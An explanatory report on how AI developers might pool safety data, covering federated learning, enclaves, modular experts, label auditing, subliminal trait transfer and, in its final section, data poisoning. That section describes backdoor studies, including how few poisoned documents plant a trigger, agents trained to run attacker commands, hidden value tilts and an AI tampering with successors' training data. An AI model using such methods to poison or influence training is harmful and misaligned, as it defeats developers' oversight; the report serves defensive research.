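Drug companies have continued with federated learning since MELLODDY ended. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* reports on a pilot called FAITE, in which five companies are testing it on antibodies and similar drugs. Eli Lilly runs a different kind of exchange, called TuneLab, in which it gives other companies access to some of its models. In return, they let Lilly train those models on their data.

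### Joint calculations with hidden inputs

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their inputs. Suppose developers A, B and C want to know how many Latvian cases they have in total. Each splits its count into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. Each then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the total, but no developer has seen another's count. A can still work out how many cases B and C have together by subtracting its own count from the total.

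This would let developers find out with little effort whether a pool could fill a gap before anyone agrees to build one. Similar methods can find cases that two developers both hold, although a search for exact matches would miss reworded copies. Training a model this way requires far more communication, because multiplying hidden numbers takes extra messages between the parties and a large network performs an enormous number of multiplications. Oldenhof and colleagues judged such methods less practical for big datasets for this reason.

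A secure enclave, which is a protected area of a processor, is usually much faster. It keeps its contents encrypted in the machine's memory, so even the machine's owner can't read them. The chip also signs a statement identifying the program it is running. A and B would first inspect and agree on a training program. A would then load its model, B would check the chip's statement and release the key that decrypts its cases, and the program would train the model and return it to A alone. B would never see A's parameters, which removes the main obstacle to federated learning between developers.

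The trained model can still contain traces of B's cases, and A can query the model indefinitely. Both developers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from commercial enclaves, sometimes by attaching equipment to the machine, so A probably shouldn't host the machine that processes B's most sensitive cases. B can withdraw by refusing to release its key for the next run, but A keeps the model it already has.

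### Combining separately trained parts

FlexOlmo offers a cleaner way to withdraw. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, developed it with several universities. It is a mixture of experts, a language model in which some layers contain several alternative blocks, called experts (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025, *FlexOlmo*). A small component, the router, selects which experts process each piece of text. Developers normally train all the experts together on all the data.

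Shi and colleagues instead started from a public model with 7 billion parameters. Each data owner takes a copy, adds a second expert beside the original one and trains it while the rest of the model stays frozen. Because all the new experts were trained alongside the same frozen model, they also work reasonably well with one another. Each owner also supplies a list of numbers that the router uses to identify the sort of text the new expert handles well. Somebody then combines the experts and lists in one model. Briefly adjusting the router on public text that resembles the private data improves the result further.

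The researchers simulated the data owners in the trial, using seven datasets, including news, computer code and Reddit posts, to stand in for closed collections. They first tried a smaller version with three of these datasets and compared it with models trained on all the data at once.

| Model | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Best earlier method of combining separate models | 43.4 |
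| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Pooled data, same computing, half the data | 46.3 |
| Pooled data, twice the computing, all the data | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo achieved about three quarters of the improvement that full pooling brought, with half the computing. Without the step in which experts learn to work alongside the frozen model, the score fell to 38.8. In the full version with all seven datasets, the average over a broader set of tasks rose from 42.4 to 52.4, a relative gain of about 24%, although the figure in the paper's abstract is 41%.

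To test how much training data could be extracted from an expert, Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and prompted the model with the opening words of each. In ten attempts per document, FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly. The rate was 0.1% for the public model, which was not trained on these data, presumably because some openings have an obvious continuation. But it was 60% for a model trained on a small dataset 100 times. Safety datasets are also small, so a developer that repeats them often in training would run a higher risk. The researchers recommend differential privacy for sensitive data.

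The router also leaks information about the owner's data. The list of numbers starts out as an average over the owner's documents, so it indicates roughly what those documents are about. *MetaMoE* (Jiang, Chen and Pan, 2026) proposes a better way for owners to pick the public text used to adjust the router. An owner's selection depends on the private data, so if B's were full of Latvian tax questions, A could tell what B has been collecting, even though the paper maintains that a selection of public documents contains no private information.

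A data owner can withdraw from FlexOlmo by having whoever runs the model delete the expert trained on the owner's data. Deleting the news expert made the model worse at writing news and hardly changed its other results. The other experts were never trained on the news data, so nothing has to be retrained. The owner still depends on everyone with a copy of the expert to delete it.

Safety training weakens some of this separation. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to the later stages of training, with one expert each for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. The original model scored 51.3 on safety tests and the combined model scored 94.0, almost as high as the safety expert before the merger. Across seven areas, the combined model averaged 49.1, compared with 50.5 for a model retrained on all the data. The combined model was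 clearly worse than the original at general chat, scoring 38.7 against 48.9.

Training only the experts no longer worked. A tool-use expert scored 20.3 with the rest of the model frozen and 46.4 when training could also change how the model reads and produces words. Morrison and colleagues therefore let each expert's training alter some shared layers, then averaged the resulting versions. If B later withdrew its expert, some of B's influence would presumably remain in those layers. The router also needed examples from every dataset. A 5% sample was enough, but B would still have to show 500 of its 10,000 cases to whoever trains the router.

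A combined model also takes more compute to run. The full FlexOlmo has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion of them at a time, compared with 7 billion for the public model. Danish researchers have made it smaller by replacing most experts with compact approximations. Their best version outperformed one with full-size experts while using less than a third of the parameters, according to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026). The researchers hope that hospitals and public bodies will eventually contribute experts trained on data they can't share. So far, the tests in *FlexMoRE* (2026), the paper on the compact version, have used approximations of six of FlexOlmo's own experts, so they don't show how well the method works with confidential records.

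None of these trials involved frontier developers, and the method would be a poor fit for their main models. Experts can be combined only if they start from the same model, and A and B have each built their own. They could instead build a shared classifier from an open model, with each company contributing one expert.

### Sharing predictions

Developers can also exchange their models' predictions. If A's misuse classifier gives an uncertain result for a Polish prompt, A could send the prompt to B's classifier and get back its prediction. B's training cases stay hidden, but B sees the prompt, which may be a user's private message. With enough of these predictions, A could train its own classifier to copy B's. B can stop answering at any time, but A keeps the predictions it has already collected.

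Gafni, Gradwohl and Tennenholtz (2024), in *Prediction-sharing During Training and Inference*, work out when competitors would agree to share predictions. They consider, for example, two lenders that predict whether applicants will repay a loan. If both lenders would accept the same applicant, they split the expected profit or loss. The lenders can share predictions about past customers, new applicants, both or neither.

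If the lenders are equally accurate, sharing predictions about both past customers and new applicants is best, because two predictions are better than one and neither lender gives up an advantage. If one lender is more accurate, and a wrong prediction costs as much as a right one earns, the more accurate lender should share nothing, because the weaker one would copy its predictions and take half the profit. In some cases, the lenders do best to share only predictions about past customers. The weaker lender then learns how often it would duplicate the stronger one's decisions, and can leave the market if too little would be left for it. Sharing only predictions about new applicants was never the single best choice in this model, but it was best in another model, where one firm knows the right rule for making predictions and the other knows more about the customers.

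The case of misuse classifiers is only partly like that of the lenders. Developer A loses nothing when developer B blocks the same attack, so the stronger developer has less reason to refuse to cooperate. But the lenders need to match each applicant across both sets of records, and two AI developers would seldom see the same prompt unless an attacker tried it on both.

### Redacted and synthetic cases

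B could also redact its cases before sharing them, replacing real names, account numbers and file contents with invented ones. This takes little effort, but it can remove the details that made a case useful. For example, if an agent deleted a customer's database because of one ambiguous line in a configuration file, and B removes that line, A can read about the failure but can't reproduce it. B can check for this by running the redacted case on the model that failed and sharing it only if the failure recurs. B could also ask customers for permission to share the full record, or look for failures in public software projects, where there is less to hide.

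A model can make synthetic cases by reading B's real ones and writing new ones with similar features. It may copy passages from the originals, most likely from unusual cases, since it has few others to blend them with. Differential privacy would limit the copying by limiting the influence of every case. If B has only three cases of some rare failure, this would remove most of what A hoped to learn from them. People would also have to check the new labels. Training on the synthetic text can also pass on traits of the model that wrote it. Once B has shared a redacted or synthetic case, it can't take it back, which is also true of a real one.

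### Checking data that stay hidden

Suppose B's annotators have wrongly marked several hundred harmless Polish prompts as harmful. If A received the labeled prompts, a Polish speaker could notice the errors by reading a sample. In federated learning with a fully shared classifier, A would only find that the classifier blocks too many Polish requests. Secure aggregation would prevent A from tracing the problem to B. It also interferes with training methods that discount suspicious updates, because most of them require access to each party's update separately.

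MELLODDY ran into several limits of this kind. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that the companies couldn't fully compare their collections because even the similarity between two companies' molecules was confidential. Secure aggregation also made it hard to measure how much each company had contributed, which is needed to set a fair exchange rate. Oldenhof and colleagues assumed that nobody would attempt sabotage, since a company that manipulated its data could harm its own model more than the others'. That is plausible when everyone wants the finished model, but less so when a participant mainly wants to damage its rivals. This incentive also doesn't prevent honest mistakes.

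One answer is to run the checks inside an enclave. An agreed program could count B's cases in each category, look for duplicates and compare B's labels with those of a classifier that both developers trust, then release only the totals. The program would find only the kinds of error that its programmers had thought of, and a classifier that is weak in Polish would miss labelling errors in Polish cases. The developers would also have to limit the number of queries, because A could gradually work out what B has by checking one prompt after another against the dataset.

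B might also pass the checks with one dataset and train on another. To prevent this, B can publish a hash of its dataset beforehand, and the enclave can reject any dataset with a different hash. In ordinary federated learning, B trains on its own servers, so A has to trust B about which data it used.

A trusted third party could read some of the cases instead. If 5% of B's 6,000 non-English labels were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain about 15 errors, and a competent reader would almost certainly notice. But if someone had planted 20 harmful cases among the 6,000, the sample would have about a 36% chance of missing them all. The reader would also need to know the languages and both companies' policies, and giving them the cases would create another way for the cases to leak. MELLODDY's outside auditor examined the platform's security, which is a much easier job than judging the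 companies' laboratory results.

A can also judge B's contribution by its effects. This is easiest with separately trained experts, because A can test the combined model with and without B's expert and delete the expert if it does harm. But if A is short of Polish training cases, it probably lacks good Polish test prompts too.

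## Checking whether contributed data are reliable

A contributor can supply bad data unintentionally. B's annotators make mistakes, its policy differs from A's, and some of its cases may be copies or out of date. If A receives the cases themselves, it can check their records, relabel a sample, compare models trained with and without the cases, and examine what a model would learn from them. Researchers have also designed rules of exchange that reward honesty, but these rules work worst for data unlike everyone else's, which is what A wants from B.

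### Faults that need no bad intent

Suppose 10% of B's 6,000 non-English labels conflict with A's policy. Adding A's 1,000 non-English cases brings the pool to 7,000. About 8.6% of the pooled labels (600) are then wrong for A, even if A and B both applied their own policies correctly. The conflicts probably cluster in topics where the two policies differ, such as election campaigning.

Models from different developers describe different rules. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) asked four models to state their policies on 45 categories of request. On copyright infringement, o4-mini claimed to refuse every request, while DeepSeek and Llama gave conditional rules. None of the three followed its stated rule reliably. On a scale where 1 means complete consistency, o4-mini scored 0.59 and the other two scored below 0.1. A would therefore learn more about B's policy from B's labels than from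 asking B's model to describe it.

Annotators disagree even when they have the same instructions. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five language models label answers about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. Every pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the answers, and the researchers expect people to disagree more. For preference data, *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement among three Chinese speakers who chose the better of two answers to each of 300 prompts.

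Oesterling and colleagues identify three causes of disagreement among 123 people who each rated the same 350 conversations. Some raters misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the user's message was harmful, when they had been asked to judge only the model's reply. Others disagreed about whether a model may simply change the subject, because the policy was unclear. Groups of raters also had different values. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) similarly attributes experts' disagreements about mental-health answers to different professional frameworks. A label that conflicts with A's is therefore not always an error that B should correct.

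Published error rates often mix mistakes with differences in policy. In *CourtGuard* (2026), three people reviewed items that an automatic system had judged to violate OpenAI's or MLCommons' policy, contrary to the dataset's label. They overturned a label only if all three agreed. The reported flip rates were 14.67% for BeaverTails and 14.44% for another dataset, ToxicChat. These figures don't measure how careless the original annotators were, because the annotators weren't applying those policies and the reviewers looked only at disputed items.

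A dataset can also have reliable verdicts but unreliable categories. Five reviewers checked every item in *ATBench* (2026), a collection of agent records for safety tests. They changed only 5 verdicts of safe or unsafe, but made 165 corrections to finer labels, such as the source of the risk. Errors in these labels would matter in a swap that sets a quota for each category.

*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) documents several other faults in 20 public datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French. One Swahili dataset of 101,014 items was a relabelled merger of three collections already in the audit. Counting it as new would have roughly quadrupled the apparent amount of Swahili data. Another dataset's web page advertised 17,150 labelled tweets in a folder that didn't exist.

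Cases can also become outdated. According to Onuoha and colleagues, translating a harmful request into Swahili got an unsafe answer from a 2023 model about 83% of the time. By 2026 developers had largely blocked this attack, but longer conversations in low-resource languages still produced harmful answers in roughly 42% to 71% of attempts, depending on the model and language. A pool of translated prompts from 2023 would mostly train models against an attack that rarely works now.

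If contributors earn access for each case they submit, they may also add made-up cases. In *Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation*, Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy (2023) point out that a participant could collect a small dataset, fit a model to it and generate any number of extra cases. These would resemble real data but add no information beyond the small dataset.

### Checking the records

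Provenance is the easiest thing to check. Onuoha and colleagues filled in a 31-field form for each language in a dataset. The form covers how the cases were produced, who labelled them, whether a native speaker reviewed them, how often annotators agreed in that language, and what the licence allows. The auditors then compared each dataset's description with the methods section of its paper and with the released files. Two datasets that seemed to contain native writing were machine translations from English.

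The separate forms matter because an average can hide poor data in one language. One project translated policy documents into Swahili and Hausa by the same method. The Swahili text scored 93 for translation quality, but the Hausa text scored 66, below the project's threshold. Annotator agreement also varied widely across datasets, from 0.75 for a set of Hausa posts to 0.13 for a collection of extreme speech from Kenya, on the kappa scale, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

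A useful record for A and B would also give each case's date, its original source, and the version of the policy its label follows. Knowing the original source would let A find relabelled copies, which a search for identical labels would miss. *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (Stoica, Song and colleagues, 2017) called for records detailed enough to trace a change in a system's results to the data that caused it. With such records, A could remove a bad batch without discarding everything B had sent. But B writes its own records, so A still has to test some of the cases.

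### Relabelling a sample

A's annotators can relabel a random sample of B's cases without seeing B's labels or knowing which company each case came from. The size of the sample depends on how precisely A wants to know the conflict rate:

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / m²

Here r is the expected rate, m is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. If A expects 10% of labels to conflict and wants to know the rate to within 3 percentage points, it needs about 384 cases. For a margin of 2 points, it needs about 864.

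A sample drawn from the whole dataset could miss a language in which most labels are wrong. If B's 6,000 cases fell into ten equal categories, A would need about 235 from each for a margin of 3 points, after allowing for the small size of the categories. That is nearly two fifths of the dataset, so A might accept a wider margin for most categories and check every case in the most dangerous ones.

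A's annotators also make mistakes, which inflate the apparent conflict rate. A can estimate their error rate, e, by mixing in some of its own cases whose labels its policy staff have settled. If the annotators contradict a share d of B's labels, and each label is simply harmful or harmless, the corrected rate is:

conflict rate = (d − e) / (1 − 2e)

For example, if the annotators contradict 16.4% of B's labels and 8% of the settled ones, the true conflict rate is about 10%. With 400 cases from each company, this estimate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way. The correction assumes that the annotators are equally reliable on both sets, which may not be true if B's cases are in languages they know less well.

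*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) audits labels with confidence sequences, which are margins of error that stay valid however often the auditor looks at the results. A developer checking another developer's data could therefore stop as soon as the data were clearly good or bad. According to the paper, auditors have to fix the list of possible labels in advance, keep the sample random and allow for experts' own errors.

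Once A knows that labels conflict, it can use a method from Oesterling and colleagues to find out where, without interviewing the annotators. They describe each text by the safety-related concepts it contains, such as ammunition, and fit a simple rule that predicts one annotator's labels from those concepts. In a test, they told one artificial annotator to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the fitted rules recovered the difference. A could fit one rule to B's labels and another to its own relabelled sample, then relabel only the topics on which the rules differ. The rules predicted 71% to 91% of labels on BeaverTails, so some conflicts would remain unexplained.

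A pool could also keep conflicting labels and attach a policy to each. *SingGuard* (2026) trains a classifier that takes both the content and the applicable policy as input, using data in which the same content can have different labels under different policies. A could then train its classifier on B's election cases without adopting B's rule. Contributors would have to write down their policies in enough detail to explain their labels.

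Software can help find ordinary mistakes. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) presents a method that needs neither a set of correct labels nor access to the other party's data. The paper tests the method on image and text classification, and leaves formal privacy guarantees and retraining on cleaned text for later work. Methods that look for labels inconsistent with the rest of a dataset will probably miss a policy conflict, because B's labels can all be consistent with one another.

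### Training with and without a contribution

The small trial described earlier tests B's cases by comparing the scores of A's model when trained with and without them. The difference between the scores is the value of B's cases, and it depends on what else is in the training set. B's Polish cases, for example, are worth less if another contributor has already supplied similar ones.

The Shapley share deals with this by averaging over every order of arrival, but it needs a result for every combination of contributors. Six developers make 64 combinations, each requiring its own training run. Valuing thousands of individual cases this way is impossible. In *Designing DSIC Mechanisms for Data Sharing*, Ayyoubzadeh, Shahnazari and colleagues (2025) suggest estimating the gain using either a limited number of such comparisons or influence functions, which approximate the effect of removing a case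 without retraining the model.

They use these estimates in an auction for training data. A buyer with a fixed budget ranks each offer by:

asking price / (quality × estimated gain)

The buyer then accepts offers in order of score, starting with the lowest. Suppose B asks $1,000 for Polish cases with a quality of 0.9 and an estimated gain of 2 points, and C asks $600 for English cases of the same quality with an estimated gain of 0.5 points. B's score is about 556 and C's is about 1,333, so the buyer chooses B first. Each winner is paid the highest price it could have asked and still been chosen, which removes the incentive to exaggerate costs.

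The quality score comes from automatic measures of cleanliness, variety, novelty and documentation. Filler from a language model might score well on cleanliness and documentation, so the auction depends heavily on the estimate of gain, which depends on the buyer's tests. If A tests its model only on harmful requests, it won't notice that B's data have made the model rude or unreliable about something else.

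### Examining what preference data would teach

A developer may be able to predict such side effects before training. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a method for preference data, which pair a preferred answer with a rejected one. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, runs the data through a model and records which concepts the model's internal activity represents. It uses these records to predict which behaviours training will strengthen or weaken. The company reports that these predictions explained about 90% of the variation in what a model later learned.

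Goodfire tested the method mainly on Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 built for its Olmo 3 models. Training on Dolci improved general performance but made models more likely to answer harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of this to pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a dangerous request framed as fiction. Other pairs taught a model to offer web links on sensitive subjects, and most of the links were invented. Goodfire also used the method to find a pattern that developers would be unlikely to test for, a cluster of stories about characters whose flatulence kills fish.

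To test the method on a known fault, Goodfire planted mentions of goblins in the data. A model trained on them brought up goblins in about half of its answers, and the method found and removed the cause. With the real data, Goodfire restored the refusals while keeping most of the gain in performance, but it only partly reduced the invented links and the flattering replies to nonsense about physics that models had learned. These are the company's own results for a product it sells.

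Dolci's creators were trying to build a good dataset and still included these faults, so an honest contributor might do the same. Ai2 (2026) attributes the successful diagnosis to openness, because Goodfire could examine individual pairs, the training recipe and intermediate versions of the model. A could examine the pairs if B handed them over, but not if they stayed on B's servers.

### Rules that reward honest data

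The checks described so far take the recipient time and money. Some researchers have instead looked for rules under which contributors do best by collecting real data and submitting them unaltered. The people running the exchange don't know what the true data look like, so under these rules they compare each submission with the others.

Chen and colleagues study participants who all want to estimate the same average. Each case costs the same to collect, and a participant's loss is its squared error plus its collection costs. The organiser splits the other participants' data into two parts and gives the participant one part intact. It adds random noise to the other part before sharing it, and adds more noise if the participant's own submission differs more from the intact part. A participant that submits filler or too few cases is likely to differ more, and so to receive noisier data. Each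 participant then estimates the average from its own cases and both parts, giving the noisy part less weight.

They prove that no participant gains by collecting less, fabricating data or altering its submission, as long as the others follow the rules. No participant is worse off than it would be working alone, and the participants' total loss is at most twice the lowest possible total. This bound is weak for small groups because the lowest possible total for m participants is 1/√m of what they would lose by working separately. It guarantees a saving of only about 18% for six developers and none for four.

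The proof assumes that all cases come from one normal distribution (a bell curve) and that everyone knows its variance. A weaker version covers data with many dimensions and other distributions of limited variance. The mechanism can't be applied to training cases without changes, because they are not measurements of a single average.

*A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* comes closer, because its method works on any feature that can be expressed as a number. Suppose the feature is prompt length. The organiser draws one prompt at random from the other participants' data, say one of 40 words, and uses B's submission to predict what share of the others' remaining prompts have 40 words or fewer. B's penalty is the squared difference between the prediction and the true share. The organiser can repeat this for many features, including numbers that a neural network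 computes from text or images, and average the penalties.

Predictions are best when they are based on real cases from the same source as everyone else's, and they improve with more cases. If the organiser knows in advance how likely each possible distribution is, a participant can't do better than being honest when the others are honest. A simpler version doesn't need this knowledge, but a participant may gain slightly by lying, though the possible gain shrinks towards zero as the submissions grow. In the paper's experiments on real text and images, participants who padded their datasets with output from generative models received larger penalties than honest participants.

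### Why the wanted data look suspicious

Both methods assume that every participant draws from the same distribution, but developers that want to correct skew have different distributions by definition. The second method also needs at least three participants. Suppose B joins three developers that each have A's mix of languages, and the organiser applies the second method to a single feature, whether a case is in English. From B's data, the method predicts that 40% of the others' cases are in English, but the true share is 90%. B's expected penalty is about 0.225, while an honest participant with 10,000 cases in the same mix as the others would have an expected penalty of at most about 0.00003.

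B could almost eliminate its penalty by submitting all 4,000 of its English cases but only 444 of its 6,000 non-English cases, because 90% of its submission would then be in English. The rule would reward B for withholding the cases that the other developers lack.

Comparing only cases within the same category would solve part of the problem. The organiser would compare B's Polish prompts with other Polish prompts, so B's overall mix of languages wouldn't count against it. But if B is the only developer with Latvian cases, the organiser has nothing to compare them with. Comparing labels has a similar problem, since a contributor with an unusual policy would look as suspicious as one that had invented its labels. Comparison is therefore most useful for detecting filler in categories that several developers already cover. To check data that fill a real gap, A would have to rely on relabelling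 by people who know the language and on trial training.

### Traits hidden in model-written data

Language models write many of the answers in safety datasets, and those answers can pass on the model's traits to models trained on them, even when a reader wouldn't notice the traits. Alex Cloud and co-authors named this effect subliminal learning in 2025. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and have it write something unrelated, such as lists of numbers. They filter out anything that refers to the trait and train a "student" model on the rest. If the teacher and student started as copies of the same model, the student often acquires the trait. Cloud and co-authors also found the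 effect with misaligned behaviour, and when the training data were computer code or written reasoning.

Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the main result, but the strength of the effect varied widely. After training on number lists from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, a Qwen model named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a control. Chess moves transmitted preferences less strongly than numbers did, and a third model, Ministral, hardly changed. For one trait, a classifier trained to tell the teacher's lists from ordinary ones did barely better than guessing. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), traits still passed through eight new kinds of task, even after both fixed rules and GPT-4.1 had screened the data.

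Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning depends on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and not when they trained the whole model. The effect also depended on context. One student model trained to prefer wolves named them in 50% of answers when the conversation opened with the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13% without those instructions. However, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that a preference did transfer when they trained all the parameters of a small model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

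For developers that exchange data, it matters more whether traits pass between different models. Cloud and co-authors generally found that they didn't, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences from an OLMo model to a Qwen model. Tang and colleagues tested many more combinations on small models and found some transfer. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control, and the typical gain when it did.

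| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between model families thus occurred but was far weaker. These experiments used lists of numbers, whereas safety data consist of ordinary language, which can convey more. Tang and colleagues cite two other studies in which preferences transferred between model families through filtered text.

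A and B built their main models separately, so hidden traits in B's answers probably pose only a small risk to A's model. The risk would be greater if both companies fine-tuned copies of one open model, as they might for a shared misuse classifier. It could also arise if B had used A's model, under B's instructions, to write some of the answers. The provenance record should therefore name the exact model that wrote each answer and include the instructions it was given. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* also proposes a method that detected and blocked hidden traits without harming task performance, though its tests used only copies of one 7-billion-parameter model.

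Model-written data can also do harm gradually. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains that in model collapse, models deteriorate as each generation trains on the output of earlier ones, whereas subliminal learning takes only one round. A shared pool could contribute to model collapse if members repeatedly used models to write new cases based on old ones and added them to the pool. If the records show which cases people wrote, members can limit how much of their training data comes from models.

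## Protecting a shared dataset against deliberate manipulation

Someone could poison a shared dataset by adding data meant to change how models behave. Researchers have planted hidden behaviours in language models with only a few hundred documents, so even a small contribution could do harm in a very large dataset. Results from learning theory show that some protection is possible if most contributors are honest and each contributor's data are kept separate, but these results assume that honest contributors have similar data. Frontier developers do not yet share such a dataset, so the evidence comes from researchers who poisoned their own models.

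### Who might interfere, and what they would want

A rival has the most obvious motive to manipulate the data, since B may win customers if its cases make A's model worse. An insider at B or at the organisation that runs the pool could alter cases without the employer's knowledge, and so could someone who broke into the servers. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its publisher calls a rough research note, describes another possible attacker, an AI system that pursues its own goals and tampers with later models' training data.

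An honest contributor can also pass on data that someone else has poisoned. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that outsiders can get text into web-based training data through public discussion sections on other people's pages. It also introduces a way to estimate how much of that text survives crawling and filtering, which earlier work had largely ignored. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), servers hosting parts of a large web dataset may later change hands, and the new owner can replace the content after somebody has checked it. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that a compromised model could pass a hidden loyalty to its successors through the synthetic data it writes for their training.

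An attacker might want to make other developers' models less accurate. A more careful one might plant a hidden trigger, or backdoor, so that a model behaves normally until a particular word or situation appears. An attacker might also try to tilt models' values, such as by making them favor one company or government. A contributor could also submit test questions that its own model passes, which would change nobody's model but would make the contributor look safer than its competitors.

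Which defences work depends on who the attacker is. A contract or a fine may deter a rival, which has a reputation and money to lose, but it won't deter an intruder whom nobody can identify.

### How few documents a hidden trigger needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption, common among researchers until recently, that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data to poison a model. That would make large models hard to poison, because even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

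The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each size had about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, and the two smallest sizes also had versions trained on half and twice as much text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise, which is harmless and easy to measure.

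The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

A pool of safety cases would be used in a later stage of training, so another experiment by Souly and colleagues is more relevant. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned cases again largely determined whether the attack worked, and varying the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 cases made little difference. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

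These results cover a few simple behaviours in models far smaller than today's frontier models. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a trigger planted in pretraining survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. A trigger that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened when they continued pretraining on clean text.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. Later stages of training on clean data then turned each model into an agent that works by typing commands into a computer. The hidden behaviour was to run a command chosen by the attacker. The table shows how often the finished agents did this at least once in 32 attempts at the same request.

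| Model size | Trigger is ordinary text in the user's request | Trigger is a rare string placed in other text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Later training on clean data didn't remove the behaviour. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, the rate was 92.0% after the first of these later stages and 92.7% after the last. The attack was also more effective on larger models, though the paper can't show whether that trend continues at frontier scale.

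Hu and colleagues also tried much less poison with the rare string. At 0.0005% of the corpus, or 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command on 1.4% of requests. At twenty times that rate, it did so on 0.8%, which the researchers attribute to chance because they could do only one run at each level. The agent never ran the command on the same tasks without the trigger. So teaching a model a complicated behaviour seems to take far more poison than teaching it to produce gibberish. But every model in this experiment was trained on the same amount of text, so the results can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share matters more.

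### Why a limit on each contributor's share does little

A pool might try to contain the risk by capping the share of the data that any one member can supply. If the harm depends on the number of poisoned cases, this protection disappears as the pool grows, because the same share allows more cases.

| Cases in the pool | 250 cases as a share of the pool | Cases that a 10% limit allows each member |
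|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.25% | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 100,000 |

In a pool of a million cases, a member could submit 100,000 poisoned cases without exceeding the 10% limit, which is 400 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed. Keeping every member's share of that pool below 250 cases would require more than 4,000 members. An absolute limit of 250 cases per member would be just as impractical, because six developers could then contribute only 1,500 in total. The figure of 250 also comes from planting one behaviour during pretraining, so it isn't a safe threshold for other attacks or for fine-tuning data.

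Limiting contributions by their share of the dataset may do more to protect against a tilt in values. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on short answers to everyday questions. The answers carried a hidden preference for the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan or Stalin. In the experiments with Catholicism, 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 were as effective as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000, so the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. The two papers planted different kinds of behaviour in different ways, which may explain why they disagree.

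### What filters catch

Filters stop some attacks completely. *Winter Soldier* (2025) reports that an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated all the planted documents as low quality, so a developer that ran it would have discarded them. Draganov and colleagues found that a search for unusual words and a review by a language model each caught every case in a standard trigger attack.

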